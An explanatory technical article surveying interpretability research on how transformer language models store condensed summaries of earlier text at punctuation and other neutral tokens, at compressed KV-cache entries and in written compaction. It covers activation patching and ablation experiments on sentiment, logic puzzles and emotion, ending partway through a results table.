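# Lossy Summaries Inside Long Contexts: When Language Models Rely on a Digest Instead of the Source

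## How a language model reads a long input, and where a summary can replace it

A large language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Some current models accept a million tokens at once, enough for several novels or a long record of work by an AI agent, a model that carries out a task by calling tools and reading the results. When a question concerns something far back in such an input, the model can use the original words or a condensed record of them made along the way. That record may be a pattern of numbers inside the model, a compressed memory entry, or a written summary that has replaced the text. Condensed records save memory and computing time but omit details, so a model that relies on one may miss a fact or fail to follow an instruction that was clearly stated in the source.

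### Attention and the KV cache

Nearly all of these models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer as a stack of layers that each add to a running record. The record is one vector, or list of numbers, for each token, and a token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. In each layer, attention adds information from other tokens, and a feedforward network then adds the result of processing each token's vector on its own. So a fact can move from one token to another only through attention.

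For attention, each token gets three further vectors, a query, a key and a value. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens before it and turns the match scores into weights that add up to one. Then it sums the values in proportion to those weights. If a(i,j) is the weight that token i gives to token j, and v(j) is the value at token j, the output at token i is

o(i) = Σ a(i,j) · v(j), summed over every j up to and including i.

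Each layer has many attention heads, which run this operation side by side with different learned settings.

The limit on the sum makes the attention causal, which means a token can read the tokens before it but not those after it. Its hidden state therefore can't reflect a question that appears later in the input. Because later tokens can't change an earlier token's state, the software can compute each token's keys and values once and store them in the KV cache. The model uses this cache to generate each new token without processing the input again.

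For example, a two-layer model might read "Lena moved to Oslo, so she now lives in", where each word and the comma count as one token. A good next token is "Norway". The source token, which carries the needed fact, is "Oslo". The model makes its prediction at the last token, "in", so information about Oslo has to get there.

On the direct route, "in" attends to "Oslo" itself, in layer 1 or layer 2. On the relayed route, the comma attends to "Oslo" in layer 1, and its hidden state gains some information about the place. In layer 2, "in" attends to the comma and gets that information. This route needs both layers because the comma's state holds nothing about Oslo until layer 1 has run. After layer 1, the comma is a summary position and its state is a summary representation, meaning that it holds condensed information about earlier text, even though a comma by itself states no fact.

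Ferrando and colleagues write out such paths for a stripped-down model with one head per layer and no feedforward networks. Let W1 and W2 be the matrices with which the two heads transform what they copy, and x the starting vector of "Oslo". With the attention weights put back in, the terms that bring x to the last token include these:

- a1(in, Oslo) · x · W1, the direct route in layer 1
- a2(in, Oslo) · x · W2, the direct route in layer 2
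- a2(in, comma) · a1(comma, Oslo) · x · W1 · W2, the relay through the comma

Every extra layer doubles the number of layer combinations. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, describes a model with 43 layers. This simplified count leaves out the tokens a relay might pass through, but it still gives 2^43 combinations, or nearly nine trillion, so nobody can tell by inspection which of them carried an answer.

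### Three kinds of summary

A language model can summarize earlier text at a comma, for example by storing the place name "Oslo" there. Such summaries form as a by-product of training the model to predict the next token, and researchers have found them at commas and periods in experiments on sentiment, for instance. "Oslo" still keeps its own entries in the KV cache at every layer, so a later token such as "in" can attend to the comma, to "Oslo" directly, or to both at once. When a small set of positions passes on much, but not all, of the information an answer needs, those positions form a partial bottleneck.

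To cut costs, developers can also train a model to read compressed entries instead of the detailed ones. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek-AI's report on a later model, storing and moving large KV caches has become a main obstacle to running long agent tasks cheaply. That model uses 890 bytes per token for the part of the cache that spans the whole input, or 0.9 gigabytes for a million tokens. DeepSeek's first model used 437 times as much per token, so a million tokens would take almost 390 gigabytes.

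Merging tokens provides part of the saving. Two methods alternate across most layers of *DeepSeek-V4*. The first merges every four tokens into one cache entry, and each new token then reads only the entries that match it best (512 in the smaller model). The second merges every 128 tokens into one entry, and each new token reads all the entries. Each merged entry is a weighted sum of the originals, and the model learns to compute the weights from the tokens and their positions in the block. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) counts 21 layers in the smaller model that select among entries and 20 that read the 128-to-1 cache. A million-token input leaves about 7,800 entries in each of those 20 layers.

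The model can also read individual tokens, but only the latest 128. Information from older tokens can reach it only indirectly, through merged entries or by passing forward through overlapping 128-token windows, one layer at a time. Over 43 layers, information could in theory travel about 5,500 tokens through these windows, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* cites earlier work in which their effective reach was much shorter.

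The published scores do not show how much merging reduces accuracy. On LongBench-V2, a test with long documents, the smaller DeepSeek-V4 base model scored 44.7, while the larger DeepSeek-V3.2, which predates this compression scheme, scored 40.2. The result rules out a collapse in accuracy, but the two models also differ in training data and much of their design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of merging.

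Other developers train a model to compress a passage into a few special tokens, and the software then deletes the passage's own cache entries. The effect on later tokens is the same, since the only information available to them from the passage is what the model learned to keep.

Written summaries are the most familiar kind. In what developers call compaction, a model writes a shorter version of an agent's history when it grows too long, and the agent continues from that version. The old text is then removed from the input along with its cache entries, and the agent can recover it only from a log or file that it can reopen. A person can read and check a written summary, which is hard to do with a vector. The model processes the summary's tokens like any other new input, and may form internal summaries of them in turn.

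### What "lossy" and "faithful" mean

Whether a summary is lossy depends on the question it is used to answer. Suppose the summary stored at the comma in Lena's sentence is "somewhere in Norway". That is enough to answer which country Lena lives in, but not which city. More exactly, a summary is complete for a question if any two inputs that produce the same summary also have the same answer to that question. If "Oslo" and "Bergen" produce the same summary at the comma, that summary is lossy for the question of which city. This definition covers only what the summary contains. A model can also fail to use information that is in its summary, and the two failures look alike in the model's output.

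Timing makes the problem worse, since summaries usually form before the question is known. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) placed a question either before or after an image in models that take both images and text. They measured how far the hidden states of the image tokens moved from their values for the image alone. When the question came first, the states shifted toward the subject of the question. Their average similarity to the image-only states fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 in the most affected patches. When the question came last, it could not affect the image tokens, because causal attention prevents tokens from drawing on later ones. Similarity stayed at 0.91, and the small remaining shift came from a system prompt before the image.

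Putting the question before the image did not improve the answers, though. On one demanding benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B, the main model in the study, scored 0.351 with the question after the image and 0.270 with the question before it. When the question came first, the image states adapted to it, but the answer position was hundreds of tokens away from the question and barely attended to it. A summary made for the right purpose therefore helps only if the model can still attend to the question when it answers. Placing the question on both sides of the image recovered most of the loss.

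A model uses its input faithfully when its output agrees with the input and depends on it. An accurate output may do neither, because a model can be right from memory or by luck. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that fetch documents for a model to cite. The paper's three conditions for a faithful citation are that the document was among those fetched, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. For example, a model that already knows the capital of Germany can write "Berlin" and then attach a document that says so. The citation is correct and identical to the one a model relying on the document would have given. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were added after the fact in this way.

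A model can also reach the right answer through reasoning that its source does not support. In *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), human annotators checked 2,044 reasoning steps from ten models against the passages the models had been given. Among the chains of reasoning with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer, and a benchmark that scores only final answers would have passed all of these. The share could be quite different in ordinary use, because the team had picked chains on which AI judges disagreed. The annotators tested only whether each step agreed with the passage, and faithful use also requires that the step came from it.

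### Why attention weights are weak evidence

Attention weights don't reliably show which parts of the input a model used, even though attention is the only way information moves between tokens. Researchers had used them for this purpose for years when Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, showed that very different attention patterns could yield equivalent predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found attention weights to be a noisy guide to importance in text classifiers.

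A token with a large attention weight may still contribute little to the output, because the weight a(i,j) multiplies a value vector that may be short or may point in a direction that the other vectors cancel. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) split a token's contribution into the attention weight, the relative length of its value vector, and the alignment of that vector with the final output. They deleted tokens from four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, in the order given by each of four measures, and measured how much the models' predictions worsened. Raw attention weights were the worst guide to which tokens mattered.

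Heavy attention to the first token of an input does not indicate which fact the model used. In Llama and other widely used models, this token often draws the most attention in 98% of heads, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), even though it carries almost no meaning. Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude that such tokens damp down weak signals from the rest of the text.

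Relays also make attention harder to interpret, because by a middle layer the state at a token mixes information from every token it has attended to. Heavy attention to the comma may retrieve information about Oslo, and attention to "Oslo" may retrieve other information that has collected there. In *Progress on Attention*, preliminary notes from the AI developer Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues treat where information moves and what information moves as separate conditions, though their early results suggest that models learn the two together.

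Researchers can test more directly what a hidden state contains by using a probe, a small classifier trained to recover a fact from it. If a probe can recover "Norway" from the hidden state at the comma, the information is present there. Ferrando and colleagues stress that this is not evidence that the model uses it.

### Tests that intervene

To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change something inside the model and watch the output. In activation patching, they replace an internal state with one from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates the method with three runs. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third run, it gets the Colosseum prompt again, but researchers replace the state at one layer and position with the state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves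 toward "Paris", the copied state contains information that affects which city the model names.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying matters. Compare Lena's sentence with a version in which she "moved to town". Copying the comma's state from the Oslo run into the town run tests sufficiency. If "Norway" appears, the comma's state was enough to produce it. Copying the town comma into the Oslo run tests necessity, by showing whether "Norway" disappears. It may well survive, because "in" can still attend to "Oslo". The comma would then be sufficient but not necessary, which is typically what happens when either of two routes can produce the answer. When an answer needs two facts from two positions, each position is necessary but not sufficient. Corrupting either one breaks the answer, and if both are corrupted, restoring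 only one does not fix it.

Most results fall between the extremes. If the second sentence says "Lima", the two routes carry conflicting facts after the patch, and the output is usually somewhere between "Norway" and "Peru". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer to measure the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers, which shows partial shifts that a count of right answers would miss.

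Patching also has limits. It detects only what differs between the two inputs, so comparing one that says Oslo with one that says Lima can reveal where the model represents the place, but not how it represents "lives in". A patched state includes the effects of all earlier layers, so a successful patch shows that the information is present at that point without showing where the model computed it. The substitute must be realistic, too. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) offers tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting the input cause a model to behave abnormally, which would make the conclusions unreliable.

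Ablation is a blunter method, in which researchers overwrite a state or a component with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and see what the model can no longer do. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note that averages are less likely than zeros to create states that never occur in normal operation. They also note that if two components do the same work, removing either one changes little, but removing both is ruinous. Some heads compensate when others fail, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which this made up for about 70% of a lost contribution. A small drop in performance after ablation is therefore poor evidence that a component was idle.

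The most direct test of a route is to block attention along it. Abhinandan and colleagues did this in all 36 text layers of Qwen3-VL-8B by setting the match score between the answer position and a chosen stretch of input to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero. When the question came last, blocking attention from the answer position to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, from 58.8%, while blocking a random stretch of the same length lowered it by 0.8 points. When the question came first, blocking attention to it made no real difference because the answer position had not been drawing on the question directly.

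This kind of block closes only the direct route. The tokens between the question and the answer have already attended to the question, so its content can still reach the answer through them. In Lena's sentence, if "in" can no longer attend to "Oslo" and the model still answers "Norway", something else must be relaying the information, which could be the comma, "so", "she" or several tokens together. To find out which, researchers can block those tokens from attending to "Oslo", or use path patching, which changes what one component passes to a single other component without changing what it passes to any others.

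## Sentiment stored at commas and periods

The comma in Lena's sentence was an invented example, but trained models do use commas this way. The idea comes from *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), which traced how several small models process positive and negative text. Some of the information went straight from words like "hates" to the point where the model answered. The rest first collected at a later neutral token, such as a comma, a period or a repeated noun, and the model used it from there when processing the tokens that followed. The team named this pattern the summarization motif. BERT, an older kind of language model, has a special token for gathering information about a whole text. The models in this study had no such token but developed something similar while learning to predict the next word.

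The revised version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), repeats the main test in six more models and describes some of the experiments more precisely.

### Measuring sentiment in a hidden state

To track sentiment through a model, the team looked for a direction, which is a vector d of length one with as many entries as the hidden state h. The dot product h · d multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. If d captures sentiment, h · d will be high at "wonderful", low at "dreadful", and in between at neutral words.

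A simple way to find such a direction is to average the hidden states at a few dozen positive and negative adjectives, then subtract the negative average from the positive one. The team tried this and four other methods, which gave similar directions. For the main experiments on real reviews they used distributed alignment search. This method trains d so that swapping the sentiment value between a positive and a negative text changes the output as much as possible. The swap replaces h with

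h − (h · d) d + (h′ · d) d,

where h′ is the state at the same place in the other text. The rest of the state stays as it was.

In Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, swapping the value along a trained direction in a single layer reversed the model's verdict on 53.5% of phrases from real movie reviews. Directions from simpler methods reversed 12 to 17%, and a random direction reversed 0.6%. The paper warns that the trained direction could overfit or push the model into states that never normally occur.

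A token's value along this direction can also depend on the words before it, as it would have to for a comma to store a summary. In "You never fail", the value at "fail" is negative in the first layers of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and positive in later ones.

### A relay through the word "movie"

The team traced a full path in GPT-2 small with prompts like "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". A good next word is "great". The final "is" could read "incredible" and "enjoyed" directly, and some attention heads do exactly that. Path patching revealed a second route beside it. The circuit has nine heads and works in three steps:

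1. Heads find the emotive words, here "incredible" and "enjoyed".
2. In the middle layers, some heads copy the sentiment of those words to the second "movie", which has none of its own.
3. In later layers, other heads bring sentiment to "is". Some read the emotive words, some read "movie", and one reads both.

The relay had only a minor effect in this model. The team measured this effect by the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for positive and negative answers. Changing what the two main copying heads sent through "movie" shifted that gap by 7% and 4%, while patching the circuit at the emotive words lowered it by 75%.

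### Two people and a party

The relay was much larger on a harder task, which used short stories. In each story, one person hates parties and avoids them, another loves parties and joins in, and both get an invitation to a gala. The story ends with a phrase like "Jack feels very", and the model should favor "excited" or "nervous" depending on whether Jack loves or hates parties. Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model that could do this.

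Information seemed to travel in two stages. The later "Jack" and the word "feels" attended most to the comma after "Jack loves parties", and the last token, "very", attended most to "Jack" and "feels". Attention patterns are weak evidence, so the team then patched the model. They wrote a second version of each story with the preferences reversed and copied value vectors from one version into the other at chosen positions.

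Replacing the values for the full phrases, punctuation included, lowered the logit difference by 75%. Replacing only the phrases before the commas, with the punctuation held at its original values, lowered it by 38%, and replacing only the punctuation lowered it by 37%. The 2023 paper describes the punctuation patch as covering only commas, but the 2024 version specifies two commas and two periods. So four punctuation tokens, out of about 35 tokens in the story, influenced the answer about as much as the phrases that stated the feeling. This is the main evidence for a partial bottleneck. Partly different heads responded to the phrase and punctuation patches, which suggests that the model has some machinery specifically for reading summaries.

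All three tests froze the attention weights at their values from the unpatched run. Otherwise, patching a comma would change the states of later tokens, and so the queries that determine where those tokens attend next. The model could then stop attending to the comma, and the test would understate how much the comma normally contributes. With the weights fixed, the drop measures how much the content at each set of positions matters under the model's original attention pattern.

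Freezing attention also limits the conclusion. The tests can't show how the model would behave if a summary were missing or wrong, because a model that could redirect its attention might go back to "loves" and still answer correctly. The tests also rely on "Jack" attending to the comma in Jack's sentence rather than the one in Carl's. That depends on queries and keys, which the patches didn't change. If the model attended to the wrong comma, an accurate summary at the right one wouldn't help.

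For the 2024 version, Tigges and colleagues repeated the patching in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The last column of the table below shows what remains of the full effect after subtracting the two partial effects. A drop of more than 100% means the model came to favor the opposite answer.

| Model | Full patch | Phrases only | Punctuation only | Remainder (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
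| Pythia-2.8b | −75% | −38% | −37% | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9b | −152% | −46% | −68% | 38 |
| Mistral-7b | −155% | −16% | −100% | 39 |
| Gemma-2b | −152% | −68% | −42% | 42 |
| Gemma-7b | −120% | −42% | −52% | 26 |
| Qwen-1.8b | −181% | −71% | −72% | 38 |
| Qwen-7b | −145% | −32% | −36% | 77 |

Punctuation mattered in every model, but its share of the full effect ranged from a quarter in Qwen-7b to almost two thirds in Mistral-7b. No other model showed the even split found in Pythia-2.8b, where the two halves add up exactly to the whole. One possible reason is that the full patch, as the 2024 version describes it, covers all value vectors, including some that neither partial patch touched. Examples are the vectors at "joins" and "avoids", which repeat each preference after the comma, and at the repeated name, which passes it on. Effects at different positions may also reinforce each other. The description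 "half of the information goes through the commas" therefore fits Pythia-2.8b on one kind of story, but not all the models tested.

### Twenty-two tokens of filler

A summary might be more useful when the original words are further away. To test this in Pythia-2.8b, the team ended each statement of preference with a period, as in "John loves parties.", and added irrelevant text after it, such as a sentence about John's red hat and bicycle. They patched the periods and the phrases separately, again with frozen attention, and divided the effect of patching the periods by the effect of patching the phrases.

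| Filler tokens after each preference | Effect of periods ÷ effect of phrases | Periods' share of the two effects combined |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 39% |
| 18 | 0.92 | 48% |
| 22 | 1.15 | 53% |

With 22 tokens of filler, the periods mattered 15% more than the original phrases, which still contributed almost half of the combined effect.

This is the paper's most suggestive result about long inputs, but it also has the least evidence behind it. Twenty-two tokens is about one sentence, and the test covered only four distances in one model with one type of story. The ratio would rise if the periods gained influence, but also if their influence stayed the same and the phrases lost some. The filler also contains pronouns and punctuation, which could hold further summaries that the ratio leaves out.

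Wording also seems to matter about as much as distance. In the original party stories, which had no filler, the punctuation had 0.97 times the effect of the phrases (37% against 38%). In the rewritten stories without filler, the ratio was 0.29. The two tests differ in several ways, including how many punctuation marks the team patched, but the gap between their ratios is as large as the one that 18 tokens of filler produced. Tigges and colleagues call the distance results only a first step, and suggest that summaries may become more important as models take longer inputs. That could be right, but four points within a single sentence can't show whether the ratio keeps rising, levels off or falls over thousands of tokens.

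### Real movie reviews

The invented stories have a comma exactly where a summary would be useful, so the team also ran a test on natural text. They took one-sentence movie reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and added "Review Sentiment:" to the end of each. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. They then ablated parts of the hidden states by replacing them with averages.

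| Ablated part | Fall in logit difference | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction at every token | 71% | 62% |
| Random directions at every token | under 1% | over 99% |
| Sentiment direction at commas only | 18% | 82% |
| Entire hidden state at commas only | 17% | 81% |

The abstract of the 2023 paper gives different figures for the same experiment: a loss of 76% with the direction ablated everywhere, and 36% with it ablated at commas. These are shares of above-chance accuracy. Guessing and a perfect score are 50 points apart, so a fall of 38 points is a 76% loss and a fall of 18 points is a 36% loss. The paper attributes nearly half of the effect to the commas because they account for 18 of the 38 lost points.

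The logit difference gives a smaller share, 18 out of 71, or about a quarter. Accuracy changes only when the model's answer flips, so a modest loss of information can lower accuracy by many points if the model was close to undecided on many reviews. The logit difference is therefore probably the better measure of how much sentiment the commas carry.

In the last row of the table, averaging out everything at the commas did about as much damage as averaging out sentiment alone. This supports the method because it shows that the result doesn't depend on the trained direction. The commas also seem to contribute little besides sentiment to this task.

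The experiment compared the sentiment direction with random directions, but did not compare commas with other neutral words. If ablating sentiment at "the" or "of" did as much harm, the model would be spreading sentiment over neutral words in general, and commas would have no special role. The source words clearly still mattered, since the model got 82% of the reviews right without any sentiment at the commas.

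The 2024 version adds a test on IMDB film reviews, most of them several sentences long. Ablating the direction at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 57%. This extends the evidence for the sentiment direction to longer texts, but not the evidence for the relay, because the team ran no test on these reviews that was limited to punctuation.

### What else a comma might hold

Sentiment is among the easiest things to summarize. To decide whether Jack is excited or nervous, the model needs only one yes-or-no fact about parties from the comma, whereas a summary of a contract clause might need to include an amount and a deadline. In the previous section's terms, the summaries in these experiments were close to complete for the questions the team asked, but nobody tested which other details of the clause they had kept. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that models use summary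 representations, but very little evidence about what those representations lose.

Punctuation seems to hold more than sentiment. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a model to reconstruct the preceding text from the hidden states of one token. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, punctuation and determiners such as "the" gave the best reconstructions, and nouns gave some of the worst. This shows that the information is present, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. Because determiners did as well as punctuation, the missing comparison in the movie-review test is also a more serious problem.

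The same team deleted all punctuation from BABILong-4k, a test in which facts are scattered among up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. These inputs are far longer than the party stories. Accuracy fell by about 3 to 5 percentage points in each of four models, such as from 42.0% to 37.7% in Llama-3.2-3B. Deleting a comma removes a cue to sentence structure as well as any summary the model might have stored there, so either loss, or both, could explain the drop. The losses also didn't closely follow the reconstruction results. Removing articles, a kind of determiner, barely changed Llama-3-8B's accuracy, which was 38.9% without them and 38.8% with the full text.

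Stronger evidence comes from work on truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2-13B statements like "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and prompted it to label them true or false. They then patched in states from the same statement about Toronto, which is true. The states that influenced the label were those over the city name, those over the statement's last word and period, and those at the point where the answer forms. In a second experiment, on statements about the meaning of Spanish words, they shifted the states over the last word and period along a direction for truth. The most effective version closed 85% of the gap between the model's responses to false and true statements.

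The intervention changed the last word together with the period, so it doesn't isolate the effect of punctuation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) points out that the period is still useful to examine because it is the same token in a true and a false sentence, so any difference between its two states must come from earlier text. A difference at the last word may simply reflect two different words. Marks and Tegmark also note that summarization at punctuation depended more on context in LLaMA-2-70B, the largest LLaMA-2 model. That counts against any simple rule that larger models summarize more at punctuation.

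### Emotion in a larger model

The models in the sentiment study are small and, by late 2026, old. The closest evidence for a much more capable model comes from Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) derived directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories about characters who feel them. They then wrote texts in which two people feel different emotions, followed by a sentence that mentions both again. At each new mention, the direction for that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the direction for the other person's emotion stayed low. This looks much like what happened at the repeated name in the party stories.

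In another test, two messages differed only in whether a couple's life had been "really hard" or "really good" lately, and both went on to mention an anniversary party in identical words. In the later layers, a small difference in happiness persisted through the shared words and became very pronounced at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. Across eight other prompts, emotion at this colon predicted the emotion of the reply better than emotion at the punctuation ending the user's message did (a correlation of 0.87 against 0.59). The colon's state seems to reflect the coming reply more than what the user wrote.

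These measurements show that emotional context is present at later neutral tokens in a large model. They don't show that the reply depends on those tokens, because the team did not block or ablate them. In other experiments, the team changed the model's behavior by adding emotion directions to its states, but this did not test which route the information takes. They also looked for a signal that tracks a character's emotion at every token and found no convincing one. They suggest that the model may instead keep this information in the keys and values of earlier tokens and retrieve it when needed, which would fit either a direct or a relayed route.

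Reliance on punctuation may also depend on the task. Gemma models relied on it in the party stories, but *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports that punctuation was necessary and sufficient in several layers of GPT-2, much less so in DeepSeek, and not at all in Gemma.

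## Logical facts stored at punctuation, compared across three models

A summary of a logic puzzle has to hold more than a summary of the party stories, because the model must track who has which property and which rules apply to them. Chauhan and Geiger (2024) reported in *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens* that a small model trained on such puzzles gathers crucial information about rules and sentences at the periods. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) then compared three models in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*.

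The results match those in the team's 2025 preprint. The final version adds baseline scores for the models before training, tests in which a line break or an "END" marker replaces the period, and a warning that the explanations are speculative.

### Three models and one kind of puzzle

The puzzles come from RuleTaker, a dataset that pairs short facts and rules with questions to answer True, False or Unknown. The paper's example is "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" Working out the answer, True, requires both the fact and the rule.

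The models were GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), a DeepSeek model for programming (1.3 billion) and Gemma (2 billion). None could do the task at first. They got 27%, 44% and 45% of answers right, and worked examples in the prompt barely helped. After fine-tuning (further training on a specific task), GPT-2 and Gemma reached 96% and DeepSeek 93%.

### Wiping all but the punctuation

To test sufficiency, the team ran a model on a puzzle up to a chosen layer, set every hidden state to zero except those at the periods and the question mark, then ran the remaining layers. In the Harry puzzle, this leaves three states. If the model still answers True, those three states held enough information to answer the puzzle. To test necessity, the team zeroed only the punctuation states. The necessity test alone could understate how much punctuation matters, because networks can compensate for a loss.

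In GPT-2, both conditions held in five of the 12 layers (layers 7 to 11, counting from 0). In DeepSeek, they held only in the first of 24 layers. In Gemma, punctuation was sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17, but no layer met both conditions.

Most of the GPT-2 result comes from the question mark, which was necessary and sufficient by itself in the same five layers, so the result is weaker evidence for summaries at periods than it appears. The question comes last in these prompts, so the model probably forms its answer at the question mark. Late in the network, any model should need that position and little else, whether or not it summarizes sentences at periods. This explanation doesn't fit DeepSeek's last layer, where punctuation was sufficient but not necessary, even though wiping the answer position just before the output should destroy the answer.

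In layers 0 to 4, GPT-2 failed without the periods, but the periods alone weren't enough. In layer 7 they were enough, and Chauhan and colleagues suggest that information passes from the periods to the question mark there. The layer 7 result is hard to accept as it stands, because the periods of the facts and rules come before the question and can't hold any information about it. With everything else set to zero, the model should have no information about the question. Either these prompts had a period after the question, or the model could get many answers right from the facts and rules alone.

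The strangest result came at layer 4, where accuracy was high when only the question mark was kept but low when everything except the periods was kept, so the model did worse with more of the text available. The team proposes that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. To test this, they kept the question mark, zeroed the periods, and restored one in 15 of the other tokens, then one in five, one in two and four in five. Accuracy was high with few restored tokens and fell as their share grew.

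The intact model has all of these tokens and still gets 96% right, so dilution can't be the whole explanation. The periods must normally prevent the problem. They might do this by supplying summaries, or by absorbing attention that would otherwise go to irrelevant words. The second fits better, because the question mark alone was enough at layer 4, so it seems to have needed nothing more from the periods.

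All these tests set states to zero, which is unlike anything that occurs in training, so low accuracy may reflect the disruption rather than missing information. For example, the question mark was sufficient in layer 4 and from layer 7 on, but not in layers 5 and 6. It would be odd for a token to have the needed information, lose it for two layers and get it back. Replacing states with averages, as in the movie-review test, would have disrupted the model less.

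### Swapping one period

Activation patching replaces a state with a real one from another text instead of a blank one. The team used a base text that begins "Dave is nice." and a second text that begins "Ben is purple." At one layer, they copied the state at the second text's first period into the first period of the base text, then asked the model, "Is Ben purple?" Nothing else in the base text mentions Ben, so the answer True is supported only if the copied state contains that fact. The score is the share of answers that fit the second text.

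In GPT-2 the score peaked at layer 4. In DeepSeek it stayed just above 20%, jumped to around 60% at layer 4, and fell back to 20%. In Gemma, swapping the period had almost no effect. The team also swapped the words of the first sentence without its period. The score started high and fell steeply, and in GPT-2 and DeepSeek the fall coincided with the peak from swapping the period. Information moving from the words to the period, and from there to later tokens, would produce this pattern, because swapping the words would have less effect once the period carried their information.

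This is the paper's best evidence that a period can summarize a fact, since the copied state would have to convey both a name and a property. It still needs a control question, such as "Is Ben green?" If the model also answered True to that after the same swap, the period would only have pushed it toward True. Some of the swap questions test only whether the original fact is gone, and any damage to the model's record of Dave would produce the same result.

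A further test on rules shows that the scores can be misleading. When the team swapped the last word of an "if–then" rule, GPT-2's score fell from about 50% in the first layer to about 5% by layer 6. When they swapped the last word of a rule like "All blue things are nice", the score never fell below about 40% in any layer of any model. Chauhan and colleagues interpret this as the models returning to that word throughout, but the 40% is more likely a floor, made up of questions that the model would have answered the same way without the swap. No attention follows the last layer, so swapping a word there can't affect the model's answer at a later token. DeepSeek's 20% on either side of its peak may also be a floor.

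### Why the models might differ

Chauhan and colleagues suggest that a small model with a short context window has to compress early, while a longer window lets a model spread information. They rank the windows from shortest to longest as GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma, but their appendix lists 1,000 tokens for GPT-2, 16,000 for DeepSeek and 8,000 for Gemma. DeepSeek has the longest window and responded to the period swap, while Gemma didn't, so window length doesn't explain the order of the results.

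They also suggest that Gemma learned by distillation, that is, by imitating a larger model. It isn't clear that this applies. The paper names Gemma 2, but its plots stop at layer 17, which fits the 18 layers of the first Gemma 2B better than the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B.

Fine-tuning is at least as plausible a cause. The team updated every weight in GPT-2 but trained the two larger models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns small additions to them. RuleTaker's sentences are short and end in periods, so full training could have made GPT-2 rely on periods more than it did before. The models also differ in size, design and original training data, and three models are too few to separate these causes. Gemma models did use punctuation in the party stories, so their design doesn't seem to rule it out.

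The zeroing tests also lack a comparison with an equal number of other tokens. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, made that comparison for next-word prediction in models without fine-tuning. They replaced all the punctuation within a set distance of a target word with line breaks and, as a control, replaced the same number of content words. In GPT-2 and OPT-1.3B, replacing punctuation did no more harm than the control at any distance tested. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, it did more harm at one of 21 distances. Replacing prepositions in OPT did more harm than the control at 16 of 21. But line breaks also separate sentences, so the models may have stored their summaries at the line breaks instead.

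In a second test, Dangal and Shakya changed the match scores so that punctuation, articles and prepositions drew 16 to 24% more attention. If models lose information because they read summaries too little, this change should help. It made no significant difference in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, and in OPT the gains at short distances and the losses at longer ones cancelled out. They conclude that these tokens matter because of what their states contain, not how much attention they get. They confirmed the extra attention only at a distance of five tokens, so the test provides little evidence about reading from further back.

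### How much text one token holds

The reconstruction experiments of Razzhigaev and colleagues measure content directly. The team combined a token's hidden states from all layers into one vector e and scored how well their trained copy of the model could rebuild the earlier text from it. For token i, the score is

C = −log P(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | e),

where the w's are the true earlier tokens. A low score means that the copy found the true text likely, so the token's states must have helped identify it. The copy is itself a language model and can guess common phrases, but that applies to every kind of token, so the ranking, with punctuation and determiners at the top, is more trustworthy than any single score.

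Besides removing punctuation from BABILong-4k, the team removed minor words, and it made the same deletions in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. "Stopwords" are common function words such as "the" and "and". The last column shows the results when GPT-4o deleted only the stopwords and punctuation that it classified as unnecessary for the meaning. The changes are in percentage points.

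| Test and model | Accuracy on full text | No punctuation | No stopwords | Neither | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8% | −0.7 | −5.1 | −5.6 | −2.1 |
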